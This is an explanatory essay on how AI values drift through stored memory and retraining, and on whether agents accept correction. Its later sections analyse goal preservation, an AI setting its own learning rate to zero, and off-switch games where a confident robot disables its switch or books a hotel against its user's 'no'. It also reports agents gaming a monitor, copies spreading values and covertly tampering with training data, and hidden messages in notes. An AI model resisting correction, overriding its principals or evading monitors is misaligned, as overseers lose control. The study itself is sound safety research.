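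This work is more relevant to values than the investment experiments are, because the models moved away from a character they had learned in training. But the weights that produce that character are unchanged, so a new session starts with it again.

### Drift through stored memory

A product with memory saves notes or records of past work, searches them for anything similar to a new request, and adds what it finds to the text the model reads. A passing remark can reappear months later as if it were an established fact. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls such memory "silently authoritative".

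Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested how memory affects an agent's safety. Their coding agent, built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked through three rounds of ordinary software problems and saved the strategies it learned. With these notes, its refusal rate on requests for harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

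They also wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each contained records of past actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. In more than 60% of cases, leading models including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro did what had earned good feedback before, even though it now harmed the user or someone else with a stake. In one medical case, the agent told a user who had been shot to take deep breaths. Without the records, no model acted unsafely in any case. Because the researchers designed the records to make a bad choice look successful, the 60% doesn't estimate how often this happens in real products.

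A simulation of 100 rounds of customer service shows that memory can change an agent suddenly. The agent answered ten test questions every ten rounds. Its safety stayed stable until round 60 and then collapsed, so a check at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings.

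Shao and colleagues told agents to treat memories as references and make their own decisions. Refusals by the coding agent rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original figure, and unsafe choices in the written cases fell from 71.8% to 51.4% on average. The drop to zero without any memory is better evidence that the notes caused the unsafe behaviour and that the models' weights still supported the safer behaviour.

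Ordinary personal details can have similar effects. In *Beyond Similarity* (2026), agents failed 19.3% of tests for sycophancy without memory and roughly 37.5 to 44.9% with it. A note that a user likes to work fast could also lead an agent to skip an approval step when using a tool. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) found that harmless memories made agents more likely to comply with most kinds of harmful request. Systems that stored detailed episodes lost more safety than one that stored more abstract notes, so the memory's design matters as well as what users put into it.

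These findings are all about behaviour. But if a system whose memory nobody clears harms someone, it makes little practical difference to that person that the same weights would have produced good behaviour without that memory.

### How values could spread between copies

Copies of a model that share a memory could pass on values as well as facts. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* describes a hypothetical AI that occasionally objects to how its developer treats AI systems. Most copies do nothing, but one writes a note urging later copies to care more about the issue, and some of those copies add their own notes. Eventually the concern is strong and common enough to motivate copies to secretly tamper with the training data for future models.

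The argument is that some values are more likely than others to be copied. A copy of the model whose only goal is to finish today's spreadsheet has no reason to influence tomorrow's copies, but one whose goal is lasting influence does. Such values could be rare at first and then become common in a shared memory, and tests before release might miss them entirely.

This may not happen often. Training on reward puts stronger pressure on a model's behaviour than choosing between text notes does, so a model that finishes training without such ambitions may be unlikely to pick them up from notes. Redwood Research calls the risk speculative and knows of no clear example.

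*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes a looser parallel that already exists, in which chatbot characters persuade users to post text online that brings out the same character in other chats. This shows that behavior can spread between copies, but not that a value has taken hold, because people have to pass the text on and the character may be only a role. An agent able to copy its own files wouldn't need people to pass anything on. It could start new agents with everything it has learned, without stealing any weights.

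### Why readable notes can still be hard to check

Text is easier to correct than weights but also easier to copy, as the table shows. The table leaves out memories stored as lists of numbers, which people can't read directly.

| | A change held in text | A change held in weights |
|---|---|---|
| Reading it | Anyone with access can read the notes | Nobody can reliably read what an update taught |
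| Deleting it | Remove one note and keep the others | Retrain the model, or restore an old version and lose later learning |
| Copying it | Copy a file | Get access to the weights |
| Spreading it | Reaches every copy that reads the memory | Reaches every copy that receives the new weights |

After months of use, the saved notes become hard to review. If a company's agents save 200 notes a day, they will have about 36,000 after six months, and reading them at 20 seconds each would take 200 hours. Even then, the reader would have seen the notes one at a time, while an agent reads the few that its search returns together, and the combination may matter more than any single note.

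The notes can also look innocent. The refund in the customer-service simulation did receive a high rating, so a reader searching for lies or hostile instructions would have skipped that record. An AI that wanted to hide a message could give harmless-looking words a second meaning.

Repeated summarising makes the history harder to follow. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how stored knowledge can become less accurate as a system repeatedly condenses it. "Would rather not have phone calls in the morning" might become "dislikes phone calls" and then "never phone". Each change is small, and if the system has discarded the original, nobody can tell that the last version is wrong.

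Testers can't easily recreate all this before release. They could fill a memory with 36,000 invented notes, but an agent in real use keeps some notes because they proved useful, and its earlier notes influence later ones. Months of that process are hard to simulate in a few weeks.

### A test procedure for a frozen model

Whoever approves a frozen model can test it in four stages to separate the effects of its weights from the effects of its history.

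1. Fix the version. Record which weights are in use, together with the standing instructions, filters, tools and memory settings. If the provider won't identify the version, treat the results as describing the service only on the day of the test.

2. Test it fresh. Start each test with an empty session and an empty memory, and repeat it enough times to measure how often each fault occurs. These results are the baseline.

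3. Test it with a history. Ask the same questions after long jobs, after emotional conversations, after a change of goal, and after the model has taken over work from a weaker one. Then add memory from real use, with the users' permission. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend suspending a system's learning at regular intervals to test it, and for a frozen model this means stopping it from saving new notes while the test runs. They also warn that small differences in history could lead to very different behaviour, so use many histories and repeat the tests after release.

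4. Clear the memory, start a new session and test again. If the results return to the baseline, the history caused the change. To find the note responsible, restore half of the memory at a time and keep dividing whichever half brings the fault back. With 36,000 notes, this takes about 16 rounds if a single note is to blame, but it may fail if the fault needs several notes together. If the fault is still there with an empty memory, check for a second store that nobody cleared and for a change of version, then rerun the baseline with more repetitions in case it missed a fault that was in the weights from the start.

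## Correct a frozen model whose values are wrong

Suppose a company that runs care homes uses a frozen model to plan its residents' days. The model puts safety so far ahead of everything else that it advises against walks, wine and visits from small children. It gives the same advice with an empty memory, so the fault is in its weights. Because the weights are frozen, the model would not learn from residents' complaints, however many they made.

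To correct a frozen model's values, someone else has to notice the mistake, decide what the model should value instead, retrain it, check that the retraining hasn't damaged anything else, and replace the copies in use. A failure at any of these steps could leave the residents indoors.

### How a value becomes wrong without changing

The model may have given good advice when its developer released it. During an epidemic, keeping visitors away from frail people saves lives. Once there is a good vaccine, the same priority mainly makes them lonely, although the model has not changed. This kind of mistake can be easy to fix, because the developer can add the new fact to the model's instructions and let the model adjust its advice.

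A new fact won't help if the model's idea of what is good for people fails in cases unlike those it learned from. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Steven Byrnes considers this problem, called concept extrapolation, the main danger of stopping an AI's desires from updating. The things people want AI to care about, such as helpfulness and human flourishing, are loose bundles of associations that normally go together, so ordinary training cases don't show which association should take priority when they conflict. Byrnes mentions the case of talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of his faith. This might make the man happier, but it might also be what he would be least likely to ask for, and an AI that wanted to help him could decide either way.

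A person deciding the case would think about it from several angles and notice how each one felt. Byrnes isn't sure what an AI without such reactions would do. It might form a preference almost at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might also replace its confused old concept with new ones it had no feelings about, and become indifferent to people.

He thinks people underestimate this problem because words like "flourishing" partly just mean "good". When people consider whether life in some strange future would count as flourishing, they in effect ask themselves whether it seems good. They draw on all their moral reactions to answer, so the word seems to fit new cases well. A model may have learned only which things people usually call flourishing, without the reactions behind the word. It could then extend the concept in ways that people would find obviously wrong.

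The reader who praised Claude Opus's morality replied that language models already reason sensibly about fairly unfamiliar cases. The reader thought their moral intuitions probably come from similar cases in their training text, from people's discussions of morality, and from training on the principles that Anthropic wrote for Claude, and saw no clear reason to think these intuitions worse than human ones. Byrnes had partly anticipated this in a footnote, where he wrote that the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so a bizarre scenario may not be unfamiliar to a language model. He compared a truly unfamiliar case to the modern world as an ancient Egyptian would see it. The reader doubted that humans cope well with such cases either, since an ancient Egyptian would be appalled that people now neglect the god Ra. Byrnes answered that he might have been thinking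 about the "flourishing" argument wrongly, and didn't settle the matter.

The reader's reply is convincing for a model that plans days in a care home, because people have written a great deal about old age, risk and freedom. It is less reassuring for an AI that changes the world so much that nothing in its training text resembles the result. Researchers disagree about how bad such a failure would be. Some expect human extinction, and others expect a future that is good but worse than it could have been. Byrnes leans towards the first view but admits that he has no crisp argument for it.

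He describes a second problem, path dependence, which he considers minor. If learning runs for long enough, people can predict roughly what the system will want from its reward function. If it stops early, prediction is harder, because the result depends on which desires the system happened to learn first, and perhaps even on the random seed. Two models trained the same way could therefore have different faults, and a developer who has found the fault in one still has to examine the other.

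### Noticing the mistake and deciding what would be right

The care-home model's fault could go unnoticed for a long time. The managers are pleased because accidents have fallen, and nobody asks the residents to rate their plans. Anthropic has developed a method for finding such faults before release, called abstractive red-teaming, which searches for kinds of request that reliably make a model depart from its intended character. It might find that the model becomes overprotective whenever someone mentions a person over eighty. But the search depends on a description of the intended character, and if that description puts safety first, the search won't flag the overprotective answers.

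Even after someone notices the fault, people may disagree about what the model should say instead. A doctor worried about broken hips, a daughter who lives far away and a resident who misses the pub would each want a different answer. The developer has to choose an answer, then turn it into training examples or a scoring rule.

The replacement value can be wrong too. Suppose the developer teaches the model to respect residents' wishes, using examples of people who understand the risks they are taking. The model then plans a day for a man with dementia who wants to walk home to a house he sold thirty years ago. The correction has created a new problem of concept extrapolation, because the model must now apply what it learned to someone who may not understand the risks.

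### Which part of training sets a model's values

Retraining a large model from scratch every time someone finds a fault costs too much, so developers usually train the existing one further. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes standard ways to stop a model forgetting, including mixing old examples into the new training and limiting changes to the weights that mattered for earlier tasks. But to correct a model, developers need it to forget some of what it learned. If the old examples include the overprotective plans, mixing them in will preserve the mistake along with the model's good habits.

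The developer also has to choose a training method. After a model has learned from a huge amount of text, developers commonly use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. They then use preference optimization, which makes the model more likely to give answers that graders preferred and less likely to give those the graders rejected.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured how far each kind of training moves a model's values. They used four models with 3 to 8 billion weights, from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. At intervals during training, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 subjects, such as whether a country should stop immigration. They used GPT-4o to rate how far each answer supported the subject, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 ratings and agreed with them 92% of the time.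 If a model's average probability of a neutral answer rose from 30% to 68%, they recorded a drift of 0.38.

Supervised fine-tuning quickly changed the models' views, in a direction that depended on the examples. When a small Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, its neutrality on immigration rose by 0.38, with nearly all of the change in the first 9% of training. Training it on Alpaca, a set of machine-written examples, hardly changed its neutrality but raised its support for immigration by 0.15. Neither collection was meant to teach a view on immigration, but their relevant examples had similar leanings. About 72% were neutral in WildChat, and 67% were supportive in Alpaca.

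Preference optimization on two popular datasets changed much less, though Bhatia and colleagues go too far in calling its effect minimal. One of the three methods they tried raised support for action on climate change by 0.27, more than the 0.15 they treat as a real change in the Alpaca experiment.

They suspected that the effect was small because the preferred and rejected answers in the datasets differed mostly in style. To test this, they wrote a new dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one answer that supported a position and one that opposed it. The table shows how far three methods then moved the small Llama model towards supporting immigration when the supportive answers were preferred.

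| Method | Change in support | What limits the change |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | A penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model |
| SimPO | 0.15 | Training has little effect once the preferred answer is ahead by a set margin |
| DPO | 0.53 | Comparison with the fine-tuned model, which matters most when the new value goes against the old one |

When the researchers reversed the preferences, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposing immigration. PPO moved it further when they reduced the penalty. A method that barely changes a model's values under one setting can therefore change them a good deal under another.

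For the care-home model, this suggests starting with new example answers. If the developer uses preference optimization, the two answers in each pair should differ in how they weigh freedom against safety, because the model won't learn much from a pair where one refusal is just more polite than the other. The experiments used small models and measured opinions in short answers, so they don't show that an agent trained this way would act on its new values. Bhatia and colleagues do cite a 2026 report of a similar pattern in the safety training of Google's Gemini models.

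### Whether the correction lasts

An older theory predicts that some corrections will come undone. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, found that aligned models tended to return towards the behaviour they had learned from their original text when someone trained them further. They call this elasticity and compare it with two springs joined end to end. If someone pulls on the pair, the softer spring stretches more. In their mathematics, the amount of training data takes the place of stiffness:

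change in fit to a dataset ∝ 1 / size of the dataset

If a model learned from 10,000 times as much ordinary text as alignment data, a small amount of new training should disturb its fit to the alignment data roughly 10,000 times as much as its fit to the ordinary text. The proof makes strong assumptions, such as that the datasets are independent and follow a particular statistical pattern, so the number is not a literal prediction. But Ji and colleagues saw the general pattern in experiments on several models. Performance fell quickly at first, then more slowly as the model approached its earlier behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those trained on more text.

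They also reported that the more deeply they had aligned a model, the faster it reverted. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on this work and suggests that new examples do the most damage when their answers differ greatly from what the aligned model would have said. A developer could look for such examples before training the model for an unrelated purpose.

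If most of the text the care-home model was trained on treats old people as fragile, teaching it to respect their choices goes against much of its earlier training. The developer might succeed in March, train the model to handle invoices in June, and find it cancelling walks again in July. The developer therefore needs to test the correction again after every later round of training, even when that training is unrelated.

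*The Lock-In Phase Hypothesis* (2025) predicts instead that a model's preferences will become firmer as it grows more capable. Beyond some point, reversing a refusal the model learned from its written principles would take more training and do more damage to its other abilities. This prediction fits poorly with the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, in which ten examples removed a small model's refusals. However, a small model from 2023 is weak evidence about much more capable ones. A capable model might also resist correction by acting to keep its values, which is a different problem from weights that are hard to train.

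### Side effects of retraining

Training a model on a narrow task can change how it behaves on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes that the answers didn't mention. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. On a small set of chosen questions, about 20% of its answers were malicious. This didn't happen when the user in the examples asked for the same code to teach a class about security.

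The model seems to have learned something about what kind of character writes such code, as well as how to write it. Similarly, if the developer just deletes the warnings from the care-home model's old plans and trains it on the result, the model may learn to be careless about medicines too. Examples that explain why a particular resident can take a particular risk should be safer, though nobody has tested that here.

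A developer who makes many versions and keeps the best may also pick one that only looks better. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) shows how this can happen even when every candidate is worse than the current model. If ten candidates are each really 1 point worse, and a test misjudges each by a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, there is about a 97% chance that at least one will appear to be an improvement. If the developer adopts the winner and repeats the process with ten more such candidates and new questions, ten rounds will lose nearly 10 points on average, even though every adopted model appeared better in testing.

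A test with sixteen times as many questions would reduce the error to half a point. The chance of a false improvement would fall to about 21% a round, and the expected loss over ten rounds to about 2 points. If every round uses the same questions, a version that won partly by luck keeps its inflated score, so a better one may fail to replace it.

### Ten faults and a team of automated researchers

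The best recent evidence that retraining works comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in small, openly available models. These included deception, sycophancy, power seeking, social bias, invented facts and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Earlier that year, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that reduced three kinds of safety failure with little human help.

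Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent read the relevant research, proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and trained the model for about half an hour on one graphics processor. A separate program then scored the result on three to five tests. The agents could see each other's scores and build on each other's methods, but they were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or use test data.

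For each test, the score was the fraction of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.9 on a test would get 0.75. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, so they couldn't succeed by improving the model on the easy tests and ignoring the hard one. A method that got 0.8 on two tests and 0 on a third would have an ordinary average of 0.53 but a geometric mean of 0. Any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions was disqualified.

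For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model's score on a test that the agents hadn't seen. The methods selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they nearly always reduced the misbehaviour in longer conversations designed to provoke it. Improvements on a single test didn't carry over in this way, so testing each fault in several ways seems to matter.

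The agents also did better than people, though the comparison wasn't fair. Twenty-eight safety researchers each spent up to eight hours on a proposal, together covering seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, and the people closed 20%. But the people never saw a result and couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that picking the highest of so many noisy scores overstates the agents' performance.

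A further experiment, closer to what a developer would need, treated all ten faults together, since fixing one can make another worse. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours correcting an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It tried over 50 sets of training data, and the best, with about 2,400 examples, raised the model's alignment score to 65%. The released version, after all of Anthropic's own alignment training, scored 72%.

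A monitor caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. The researchers reported no methods that came from cheating, but they warn that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection and that others might.

Anthropic first published the work as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which is more accurate because the agents could improve only what people already knew how to measure. Chen and colleagues point out that new or rare faults have no tests, and that some faults may appear only after days of work, which would make each attempt slow and expensive. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the corrections would survive a lot of further reinforcement learning on other tasks, and the theory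 of Ji and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that they would.

The care-home model's fault isn't on the list of ten, so someone would first have to write several good tests of whether a plan gives an old person enough freedom. The retraining might then take a weekend.

### Replacing the copies in use

If the model runs on the developer's servers, replacing it can be quick, although customers who have built products around the old version may ask to keep it. The care homes should also review their saved notes. A new model that reads two years of cautious plans may keep writing cautious plans, as some of the models tested by Menon and colleagues continued the drift of the model before them.

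If the developer has published the weights, it can't recall the old copies, so it has to publish a corrected version and ask people to switch. Some users will never hear about the correction. Others will have trained the old version further and would have to repeat that work to switch. A few may prefer the old values. Because the weights are public, a care home that notices the fault can also fix it without waiting for the developer.

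Anyone approving the publication of weights should assume that some copies will keep their present values for as long as people find them useful.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

Suppose nearly everyone thinks old people should stay safely indoors, including the managers, the residents' families, the developer and the people who write the tests. Nobody would report a fault, so nobody would start the correction procedure, even if every step of it would work.

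The philosopher William MacAskill worries about this on a much larger scale in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Earlier societies were confident about values that now seem terrible, and he argues that the abolition of slavery was not inevitable. People today probably have serious moral blind spots too. In the past, other values got a chance when rulers died and empires fell. But software can be copied exactly and doesn't age, so whoever controlled advanced AI might keep one set of values in power indefinitely. MacAskill calls this value lock-in, and he wants societies to leave room for moral disagreement and experiment before anything becomes permanent.

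The argument gives a good reason not to make present values permanent, but it doesn't show that values left open to change will improve. The people who kept past values from becoming permanent included conquerors as well as reformers.

*ProgressGym* (2024), by Tianyi Qiu and colleagues, was an early attempt to make the problem testable. Qiu's team trained 18 language models on texts from nine centuries to reflect the values of different periods. An AI then had to follow values as they changed from one century to the next, predict the next change, and cope with the possibility that its advice might influence the people it was learning from. The simplest methods either kept updating the AI or projected past trends forward.

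A projection like this can continue a moral trend, and ProgressGym can show whether an AI keeps up with it, but people still have to judge whether the trend is an improvement. Old books also mostly record what literate people thought, so the values of a period's slaves or servants may hardly appear in them.

### How a model and its users can convince each other

A mistake may become harder to notice once people start asking an AI about it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) describes a loop in which a model learns opinions from its users, repeats them with apparent authority, and then learns from users who have become more confident in them. Users take the model's answer as independent support, although it partly repeats their own opinions.

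Their mathematical version has one AI and N − 1 people, all trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. Everyone keeps making their own imperfect measurements. The AI gives each person's opinion a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's opinion a weight of λ₂, where 1 would mean trusting it as much as their own. The group converges on a false belief if

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

The formula comes from following a small amount of unjustified confidence round the loop. The AI multiplies it by λ₁ and passes the result to N − 1 people, each of whom multiplies it by λ₂, so each trip multiplies the total by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. With 100 people and both weights at 0.12, this product is 1.44, so the confidence grows about 38-fold in ten trips and overwhelms any new evidence. With both weights at 0.08, the product is 0.64, and about 1% of the confidence is left after ten trips.

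Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model playing members of the public. Each held an opinion on a subject such as whether population decline is good for young people. Another copy played an expert, whose views came only from summarising everyone else's. In one run, opinions started in two opposing groups and were tightly clustered after 200 rounds. This shows that the loop can produce agreement, at least among language models told to trust an expert.

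They also studied real users' messages in WildChat and found that the range of ideas dropped suddenly after new GPT versions were released and stayed lower, though in some cases it rose instead. The drops are consistent with the loop but don't prove it, because a new version may also attract different users or lead people to use it for different tasks.

Freezing a model interrupts this process only until the next version, because developers train each new version on recent text and preferences, which conversations with the previous version have partly shaped. If a model never learned from its users, λ₁ would be 0 and there would be no loop. A developer who retrains often to correct mistakes may also be strengthening the mistakes that the model shares with its users.

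The mathematical version is too optimistic about moral questions because it assumes that everyone keeps measuring the truth for themselves. No instrument measures how much freedom an old person should have, and the closest thing to a measurement may be the experience of someone who has spent a year indoors.

### Who could notice an error that the evaluators share

That makes the residents the most useful people to ask, but the managers never consulted them. When free people broadly accepted slavery, the slaves objected. People harmed by a value have a reason to examine it that the people who benefit from it lack. They can also be wrong, and some will have adapted to their situation by no longer wanting what they can't have, so they don't complain.

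People from other countries may also notice a problem. The questions in the study by Bhatia and colleagues came from a collection by contributors in 75 countries, and someone from a country where old people commonly live with their families might find the care home's rules strange. A second AI is less likely to help if it learned from mostly the same text as the first. In the study of automated researchers, Claude Opus 4.8 both ran the agents and monitored them for cheating. That arrangement is reasonable for catching broken rules but poorly suited to finding a moral error that all copies of the model share.

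The first objection could come from the model itself. Its training data includes the arguments of people whom most of their contemporaries ignored, and it might advise a manager that a resident's boredom matters more than her risk of falling. Evaluators who disagreed would probably record this as a fault and train it away. A model that condemned slavery in a slave-owning society would have failed its tests in the same way, and better correction methods would have removed that opinion faster.

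Nobody can tell in advance which unpopular answers are right, and most are probably wrong. But a developer can keep the answers it trained a model to stop giving, along with the model's reasons, and show both to the people they concern. In the care home, that would mean reading the rejected plans to the residents.

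## Check whether the system will take a side

The care-home developer could retrain its model without worrying that the model would try to stop it, because the model only planned people's days. A more capable agent might understand what retraining would do to it and be able to act on that knowledge, so it might try to prevent retraining even if its weights were easy to change. Researchers call a system corrigible if it accepts correction, including shutdown, and doesn't try to avoid it.

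### Why an agent might protect its values

*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes a man who desperately wants to prevent nuclear war and is making steady progress on a disarmament project that will take years. Someone offers him a drug that would make him blissfully content with the world as it is. He refuses because, once content, he wouldn't finish the project. He is judging the future by what he wants now, and by that standard a future self who wants something else will do worse. He can reason this way without fearing change or being attached to his own personality.

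In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems would protect their goals for this reason, though a few exceptional ones would want to change them. He used "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it, so an AI could have this one without a built-in instinct for self-preservation. Steven Byrnes also cites a 2016 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that preferences about consequences are stable by default when an agent reflects on them.

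An AI could protect its desires by staying away from experiences that might change them, as Byrnes does by avoiding cigarettes. If it could edit its own code, it could also set its learning rate α to 0, which nobody can do to a brain. A developer might therefore release a system that learns continually from reward and later find that it had frozen its values as they were, good or bad.

Byrnes calls goal preservation "a very strong default" but doesn't think it is inevitable, because an agent's other desires can lead it to accept or even seek some changes to its goals. People often welcome changes in what they want. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he explains this by asking why anyone has preferences about their own desires. An ordinary planner has them because wanting something makes getting it more likely. If it wants to cure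 cancer, it also wants to keep wanting that until cancer is cured.

People's preferences about their own desires come mostly from approval reward, so someone can crave sweets and wish they didn't, or hate homework and wish they liked it. Approval reward gives people no general reason to keep their desires as they are, and Byrnes thinks it also makes accepting correction seem natural. Most people would agree that if someone hates the way you are trying to help them, you should try another way.

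If he is right, an assessor should check whether an AI has anything that functions like approval reward, because agents built mainly by reinforcement learning would lack it by default.

### Three ways to judge a change in values

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent that can rewrite its own goals would do so. The agent has a utility function, which scores each situation from 0 to 1 according to the agent's ultimate goals. At every step, the agent chooses both an ordinary action and its next utility function. It tries to maximise its total score, in which each step counts γ times as much as the one before, with γ below 1.

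One of their examples is an AI that plays chess by typing its moves. It discovers a bug that would let it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the AI scores an average of 0.6 per step by its current function, for a total of 0.6 / (1 − 0.9), or 6. If it used the bug, it would stop trying to win. It would then average only 0.1 per step by its current function, for a total of 1, but it would score 1 at every step by the new function, for a total of 10.

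| Agent | How it judges the future | Keeping its goal | Using the bug | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the goal it will have at the time | 6 | 10 | Uses the bug |
| Ignorant | By its present goal, assuming it will go on playing as it does now | 6 | 6 | Could do either |
| Realistic | By its present goal, allowing for how the change would affect its play | 6 | 1 | Leaves its goal alone |

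The hedonistic agent ends up not caring about chess at all. In the worst case, it cares only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score, which could make it hard to stop. This differs from wireheading because the agent changes what it wants rather than its reward signal.

The ignorant agent has no incentive to change, but it might damage itself by accident because it doesn't account for how a change would affect what it does later. This ignorance also helps the developer, because an agent that never considers being changed has no reason to guard against it. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) points out that Q-learning, a common reinforcement learning method, behaves as if the agent will always act optimally in future, and so disregards the possibility that someone will change it.

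Everitt and colleagues proved that if the realistic agent starts with the best strategy by its original utility function, every strategy it later switches to will also be best by that function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) reached a similar conclusion earlier for agents that change themselves only when they expect a definite gain. The newer proof also covers agents that choose arbitrarily when two options are equally good.

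The agent and its situation are highly idealised. The agent knows exactly what each change to itself would do, and neither its utility function nor its beliefs about the world depend on those changes. The theorem doesn't rule out tampering with the chess program to report false wins. It also covers only changes that the agent makes to itself, but Everitt and colleagues conclude that a realistic agent would resist if its designers tried to replace a utility function they had got wrong.

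They give a similar warning about agents that are supposed to learn what to value. If learning changes the utility function, a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn. This is a serious problem if we rely on continual reward to repair bad values, because the agent has a reason to switch off the repair. Ordinary chess practice wouldn't cause the problem, because an agent whose goal is simply to get reward keeps that goal however much it learns about getting it. But in the brain-like AI that Byrnes describes, reward changes the desires themselves, so an agent with enough foresight might object to some of the updates.

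### An agent that is unsure what people want

The realistic agent resists correction because it treats its utility function as settled. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead models a robot that is trying to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

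Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with a probability of 0.6 and −10 with a probability of 0.4.

- Acting without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because a human who knows which case it is will allow the action only if it is good.

The robot gains 4 by waiting instead of acting, which is exactly the expected loss that the human prevents. If U is the value of the action to the human, the general formula for the gain over the robot's best alternative is

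Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0)}

The first term, 6 here, is the advantage of waiting over switching off, and the second, 4, is the advantage of waiting over acting. As long as the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, both terms are above zero, so its best choice is to wait and leave the off switch alone.

This works only because the human's decision gives the robot information about whether the action is good. If lightning switched the robot off half the time, regardless of whether the action was good, waiting would be worth 1 and acting would still be worth 2, so the robot would do better to protect itself from lightning.

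The gain also shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. In the table, the payoffs stay the same and only the robot's confidence that the action is good changes. The last column shows how often the human would have to give the wrong answer to wipe out the gain, assuming wrong answers are equally likely for good and bad actions.

| Robot's confidence | Acting | Waiting for an informed human | Gain from waiting | Human error rate that removes the gain |
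|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 | Any error |

With these payoffs, the robot should defer only if the human is less likely than the robot to be wrong. A robot that is completely certain gains nothing by waiting, and if it thinks the human might make a mistake, it does better by disabling the switch.

A frozen model that is overconfident about what people want would therefore have little reason to defer to them. But learning doesn't necessarily help, because an agent that keeps studying people's preferences may grow more certain about them and defer less, which is reasonable if its certainty is justified. Making the agent extremely unsure isn't a solution either, since it would then be bad at choosing what to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe overconfident agents as difficult to correct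 and underconfident ones as ineffective.

### When the human is wrong, or the robot's model is

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot shouldn't always defer. It would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool to show him an off switch. But if the car decides for itself whose judgment is good enough, it may treat competent adults like the toddler.

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), the philosopher Sven Neth shows how easily this could happen. He describes an assistant called Rob that is considering booking an expensive hotel for its user, Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, while asking first is worth 40.5 if Alice's answer is perfectly reliable. If there is more than about a 1.2% chance that her answer is misleading, Rob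 does better to book without asking.

Rob is 90% sure that Alice would like the hotel, and it will defer to her only if her error rate is below about 1.2%. That is far less than the 10% the table above might suggest, because a bad booking would leave her only 5 worse off on average, while wrongly rejecting a good one would leave her 45 worse off. People mishear questions, lie and deceive themselves about what they want, so an error rate above 1.2% is plausible. Rob could also listen to Alice without deferring to her, by asking, hearing her say no, and booking anyway.

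Ignoring Alice is sensible if Rob's initial beliefs about her are sensible. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a related result by Milli and colleagues, who found that when people are imperfectly rational, an AI that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that obeys their orders. Neth objects that the off-switch game was supposed to save designers from writing down human preferences correctly, but they would now have to give the AI the right initial beliefs about those preferences, which is probably just as hard.

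An AI that almost always deferred would still be dangerous if it made an exception for something irreversible. Neth borrows Stuart Russell's example of a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. An AI confident enough in the plan might carry it out without asking.

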